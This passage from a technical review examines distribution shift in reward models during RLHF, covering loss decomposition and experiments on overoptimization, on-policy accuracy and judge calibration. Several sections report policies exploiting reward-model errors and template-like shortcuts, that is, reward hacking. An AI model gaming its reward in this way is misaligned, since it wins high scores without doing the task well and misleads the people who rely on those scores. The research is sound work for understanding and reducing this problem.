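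A prior shift would leave the score distributions of good and bad responses unchanged, so researchers can test for it by comparing each distribution before and after training. In the four-response example, the average score of a bad response rises from 0.06 under the initial policy to 1.98 at β = 0.25, which rules out prior shift. The verifier audits described earlier used a version of this test.

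Researchers can also compare the share of good responses at each reward score before and after optimization. Within each prompt, this share stays constant if optimization is an exact exponential tilt and judgements are stable. Under prior shift, it would rise at every score as good responses became more common. A change in the share doesn't prove that the raters' standard has moved, because departures from the tilt or pooling across prompts can also change it.

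### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a more complete test, which splits a model's extra loss into a part from P(x) and a part from P(y|x). The difficulty is that one can compare old and new judgements only on inputs that both datasets contain. They therefore define a shared distribution, which gives an input a high probability only if it is common in both datasets:

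p_shared(x) ∝ p_old(x) · p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x)).

Write R_old(x) for the model's expected loss on input x under the old judgements, and R_new(x) for its expected loss under the new ones. The total increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- harder mix: E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- changed relation: E_shared[R_new − R_old]
- new inputs: E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new]

The harder-mix and new-inputs terms both measure covariate shift. The harder-mix term is large if the new data contain more of the cases that the model already did badly on, and the new-inputs term is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. The changed-relation term measures concept shift because it compares old and new judgements on the same inputs.

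Instead of the input itself, the method can also use a description of it, such as a subset of its features or a network's internal representation. Cai and colleagues point out that even the label can be used, which makes the method a test for prior shift. The four-response example shows how much this choice matters. The earlier filter, which accepts responses scoring 1 or more, misclassifies 10% of the initial policy's responses and 78% of the policy's responses at β = 0.25. The table splits this 68-percentage-point increase in three ways.

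| Input described by | Harder mix | Changed relation | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full response | 3.4 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Its tone (confident or plain) | −3.6 | 69.7 | 1.7 |
| Its true label | −1.7 | 62.8 | 6.8 |

The whole increase is covariate shift when we condition on the full response, but nearly all of it looks like concept shift when we condition only on the tone. The row for the true label shows that the filter's error rates within each label have changed, which would not happen under a prior shift.

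In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the split suggested different repairs. They trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict employment, without education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the split attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the new-inputs term dominated, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were merely underrepresented, the harder-mix term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

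A result from Cai and colleagues is relevant to DIAL, which makes old and new responses look alike to the reward model. They examined DANN, an older method of the same kind, on satellite images from different years and regions. DANN reduced the loss from shifted representations, but the loss from a changed relation between representation and label grew, and DANN did no better overall than ordinary training. The joint-error term in domain-adaptation theory represents this risk.

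The usual way to estimate the split is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its probabilities as weights. With two known policies and the same prompts, a developer could calculate that probability exactly, as π/(π + π1) for equal samples. These weights stay bounded, unlike importance weights, but the two policies may have few responses in common to compare. In the earlier example with 100 word choices, only about 2% of the new policy's responses are at least as likely under the initial policy. The changed-relation term would describe that small overlap and would not reflect a change in how raters judge the other responses.

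An average can also hide opposite changes. A reward model might improve on short answers and get worse on code, with no net loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the split between input shift and outcome shift to subgroups. Its method first checks whether either kind of shift causes a large drop for some sizeable group, and only then searches for the variables responsible. An expert has to decide beforehand how large the group and the drop must be to matter.

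None of the experiments below carries out the full split on a reward model while a policy trains against it, and perhaps no published study does. Each gives a partial answer that depends on which factors its design holds fixed.

### Overoptimization under a fixed judge

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in 2022 in gold-model experiments, which hold P(y|s, a) fixed. Covariate shift alone can therefore cause overoptimization, but these experiments do not show whether human standards also change during training.

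Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models on creative writing. Their generative reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the higher-voted story in each pair as better. The gold model then relabelled about 21,800 further pairs, which they used to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice.

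The policy at each stage received two Elo ratings, one based on the gold model's verdicts and one on the small judge's. The ratings diverged most clearly when the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters each and the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under its own judge and fell from 803 to 502 under the gold model. Absolute ratings aren't comparable between the two scales, but differences within each scale are. The fitted ratings imply that the step-460 policy would beat the step-320 policy in 72% of comparisons decided by the small judge, but in only 15% of those decided by the gold model.

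This is one run, and the ratings are noisy. The gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end. The rating peaked at step 320, and the highest of several dozen noisy ratings will usually be followed by lower ones even if nothing is wrong. On average across eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges ended 130 points below their peak, and those trained with judges that gave only a verdict ended 60 points below. A loss of 60 points is within the range of ten-step fluctuations, but a loss of 301 is harder to attribute to noise.

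Raychev and colleagues trained their judges only on human-written stories and then used them to judge a model's stories, so the inputs had shifted even before policy optimization started. A judge's accuracy on human-written pairs poorly predicted how well it trained a policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher gold peak in seven of eight settings. In a separate comparison, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. These results would be expected if human-written and model-written stories differ in distribution and each judge makes errors in different places. But the two types of judge also differed in training method, and the researchers say that their data do not identify a mechanism. They had no reliable record of on-policy accuracy (how often a judge and the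 gold model agreed on the same pair of new stories), which would settle the question.

Larger judges led to considerably higher gold ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of a run's five best gold ratings was 1467 with a verdict-only judge of 4 billion parameters, 1513 with one of 8 billion and 1630 with one of 14 billion. The judges trained on the same labelled stories, so more labels can't explain the gain. The gain is consistent with misspecification, because a larger network can match the gold model more closely, and equally consistent with thin coverage, because larger pretrained models tend to be more accurate on text unlike their training examples.

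The gold model is also a learned judge. It agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, and its errors may grow as the policy moves. In one setting, it gave a high rating to the policy at a verdict-only run's peak, although 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. A different, larger language model compared the best policies from the two types of judge and preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covariate shift can make a judge diverge from a fixed reference, but weak evidence about the stories' quality for human readers.

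Correcting for covariate shift could in principle test the diagnosis, because the correction should help only if the diagnosis is right. The ablation by Ackermann and colleagues can't test it, because the weights were almost equal.

### A gold test that also changes the prompts

Most gold-model studies test the policy on prompts much like those it trained on. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used different prompts for testing in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, marked each criterion during training. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the policy's answers to a separate benchmark. The medical benchmark had 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

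On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science benchmark, the model's score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Average reward on the training questions was 98% and 95% late in the two runs.

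The benchmark prompts and both judges stayed the same, so the gap widened because the policy's answers changed. How much it widened is harder to interpret, because a policy that has learned to satisfy the training rubrics may behave differently on questions and criteria it never trained on. The decline therefore mixes errors in the training judge with poor transfer to new prompts. Separating the two would require having the stronger judge score answers to the training questions.

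Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift its curve by a constant, not bend it, but this is true only if the bias is the same for every answer. A judge that always marks down bulleted summaries has a fixed standard, but its average error grows as the policy writes more of them. The researchers concede that the curves alone can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. They also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's answers had changed, and both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts.

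Their remedy was to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the same shortcut every time. Ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The judges and test prompts were unchanged, so the fixed set of rewarded criteria probably caused part of the decline. Even with the remedy, the science score still fell by 16 points.

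### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

The most informative measurement of covariate shift keeps the prompts and labelling fixed and changes only the source of the responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The models differed in the share of training pairs that came from the initial policy, a fine-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B. The remaining pairs came from the original dataset, whose responses were written by other language models. The same gold reward model labelled every pair. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair the same way as the gold model.

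| Share of prompts with pairs from the initial policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on the other models' responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

A reward model trained without any of the policy's responses ranked 76.2% of the dataset's own pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's. Lack of relevant training data explains only part of this 17.5-point gap. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses reached 66.0% on them, which recovers 7.3 points and leaves 10.2. The policy's responses are evidently harder to rank, perhaps because two samples from one model tend to be similar in quality.

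With half the prompts switched to the policy's own pairs, the reward model recovered 5.3 of the 7.3 points on the policy's responses and lost only 0.4 points on the other responses. This fits the earlier result that a moderate share of fresh labels limits the coverage coefficient.

"On-policy" here refers to the initial policy, and the accuracies describe the reward models before any policy optimization. They reflect the shift a developer faces when starting from a public dataset whose responses come mostly from other models. The shift could be worse later in training, since the policy then moves specifically towards responses that the reward model overrates, as in the four-response example. Razin and colleagues observed that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

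That observation has a second possible explanation, which is the paper's main subject. Policy optimization depends on differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write. If a reward model gives these responses nearly equal scores, training is slow even if it ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores, and the gold reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. In their five trained reward models, the variance of the scores also fell from 0.63 to 0.31 as the share of on-policy pairs fell from 100% to 0%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the poor training results came from wrong rankings and how much from low score variance.

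The policy's final performance is thus an unreliable measure of shift in the reward model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using 13 public reward models and four initial policies. They measured each reward model's accuracy, trained each policy against it, and recorded the gain in gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, predicted the gains markedly worse than accuracy on examples from the policy's training prompts. That difference is consistent with covariate shift, but the benchmark changes the prompts and the source of the labels as well as the responses.

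Shang and colleagues also tried giving each test pair more weight if the policy was likely to write its responses. This helped only sometimes, although it should have helped if improbable responses were the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly. Ignoring a wrong ranking when every rejected response scored below the policy's average helped more often, because training pushes the policy away from such responses anyway. So the harm from a ranking error depends on how the responses' scores compare with the policy's current scores, as well as on how often the error occurs.

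Their theory also qualifies the warnings about thin coverage. For a simplified policy trained by exact gradient steps, they prove that reward errors on very improbable responses barely affect the policy for a limited time. With features and errors of size at most 1, the policy stays within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the one trained on the true reward up to time 1, if the wrongly scored responses have a combined starting probability below about 9 in a million. For the same guarantee up to time 2, that probability must be below about 4 in ten billion. The exponential tilt describes where training would end up, and a short run may stop long before one extremely rare response takes over. This could explain why the declines in Raychev's and Yang's experiments came late, but neither study reports how common the overrated responses were at the start.

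### Changing prompts and responses separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the two sources of covariate shift. They tested a public reward model on summaries with human preference labels, after randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the original posts, the summaries, or both. Accuracy fell in every case, but much more when they altered the summaries. Even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than they had expected, which suggests that the model's scores depended partly on the summaries alone.

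Random words are a poor imitation of policy optimization, which produces fluent text and exploits errors in the reward model. The labels may also be wrong, because they appear to be the preferences for the unaltered summaries, and a person shown two summaries full of random words might well have no preference. If so, part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from the labels, not the reward model. Pikus and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations don't represent all distribution shifts.

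Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested more realistic shifts in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new responses to prompts from its validation set. Llama 3 8B generated one set of these responses before several rounds of preference training and another set after, and GPT-4 labelled them using the dataset's original protocol.

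The response-shift test keeps the prompts and labelling procedure fixed and changes the responses through real policy optimization. However, nobody had optimized Llama 3 against the reward models under test, so its responses had no particular tendency to exploit their errors. The study mainly compared ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit reward, which scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. The implicit reward did worse under both kinds of shift. Over two rounds of further training, it also produced a weaker policy, with a win rate of 11.1% against GPT-4 versus 13.9% with the ordinary reward model.

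Lin, Seto and colleagues report larger drops in accuracy on entirely different datasets. A 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback was right 77.5% of the time on held-out pairs and 65.6% on five other datasets. One trained on human judgements of chatbot conversations fell from 75.3% to 62.2%. But GPT-4 labelled some of these datasets and people labelled others, so the labelling standard changed along with the prompts and responses. Some of the drop may well be concept shift, meaning that a different judge would give a different verdict on the same pair.

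A newer study has the same limitation. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models across preference datasets that differ in prompts, response style and source, and labelling policy. It notes that even datasets in the same broad category, such as helpfulness, differ substantially in prompt and response length. Because these factors vary together, the paper concludes that its measurements don't identify any one of them as the sole cause of the lost accuracy. Such tests can help show whether a reward model is robust, but they can't be evidence for covariate shift over concept shift.

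### Calibration while the policy trains

Probability scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct answers, for example if 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Measuring calibration during policy training is therefore close to comparing the share of good responses at equal scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured it in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* for a judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct, without seeing the answer key.

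The judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze the judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against it for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems and checked all 25,600 of Qwen's answers against the answer key, without using the results in training. For comparison, they repeated the run with a standard judge that used the same language model's probabilities for the option letters, adjusted in the same way.

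The main measure, expected calibration error, is the average absolute difference between the mean score and the share of correct answers across ten score ranges, weighted by the number of answers in each range. It was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the standard one, each measured on the policy trained against it. Throughout the run, the new judge's average score was 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, while the standard judge's was 9 to 13 points below.

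This suggests that the meaning of a given score didn't change much during the run. It isn't quite proof, because the calibration error pools answers from all 100 steps, so opposite errors early and late could cancel. The step-by-step gap has a similar limitation because it pools all the scores. A table of the share of correct answers by score range and stage of training would reveal any such cancellation.

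The run also wasn't a severe test, because accuracy on held-out problems rose only modestly, from 72.2% to 76.8%. If this had been a pure prior shift, and the judge gave correct answers 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, its average score would have risen by about 3.3 points and the gap between score and accuracy would have changed by only 1.4. The observed gap varied by about 2 points, so the measurement can't distinguish prior shift from a constant share of correct answers at each score. It does make a large drift unlikely over this range.

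Changing the prompts disturbed calibration more than 100 steps of policy training did. In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the initial policy mostly failed. This is a mild change from the full training set, with a prompt coefficient of about 1.8 in the terminology of *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Yet the judge went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

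A prior shift can explain only part of the judge's errors. Of the answers used to adjust the judge, 36% were correct. Its scores were too low on the full training set, where the initial policy solved most problems at least half the time, and too high on the hard problems, where fewer than 36% of answers were correct. A change in label frequency would cause errors in these directions, but it would leave the AUC unchanged, and the AUC fell from 0.956 on the full set to 0.89 on the hard problems. The scores of correct or incorrect answers must therefore have changed as well, so updating the label frequency alone would not fully correct the judge's scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend adjusting the judge again on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

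The same score also corresponded to different accuracy in different subjects. Before adjustment, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct 94% of the time on a general knowledge test, 87% on mathematics and 74% on programming. The researchers attribute the programming result to missing information, since a judge that reads a program without running it can't detect that it fails a hidden test. No answer's correctness changed in any of these comparisons, but to someone who saw only the scores, the relation between score and correctness would seem to vary, much as it did for tone in the four-response example.

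Better calibration has not been shown to produce a better policy. The new judge raised accuracy by 4.65 points, compared with 3.35 for the standard judge and 4.75 for the answer key. Each run used a single seed, so the difference between the judges could be chance. Both researchers work for the company that built the new judge.

Their records would still suit Cai and colleagues' method, because they pair the policy's answers at every step with the judge's score and a verdict from the answer key. If the method conditioned on the full text, the changed-relation term would be zero, because the key is fixed. If it conditioned on the judge's score or internal representation instead, the split would show how much of any lost accuracy came from answers that the judge could no longer tell apart. For tasks without an answer key, researchers would also have to pay raters to judge the initial policy's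 responses a second time.
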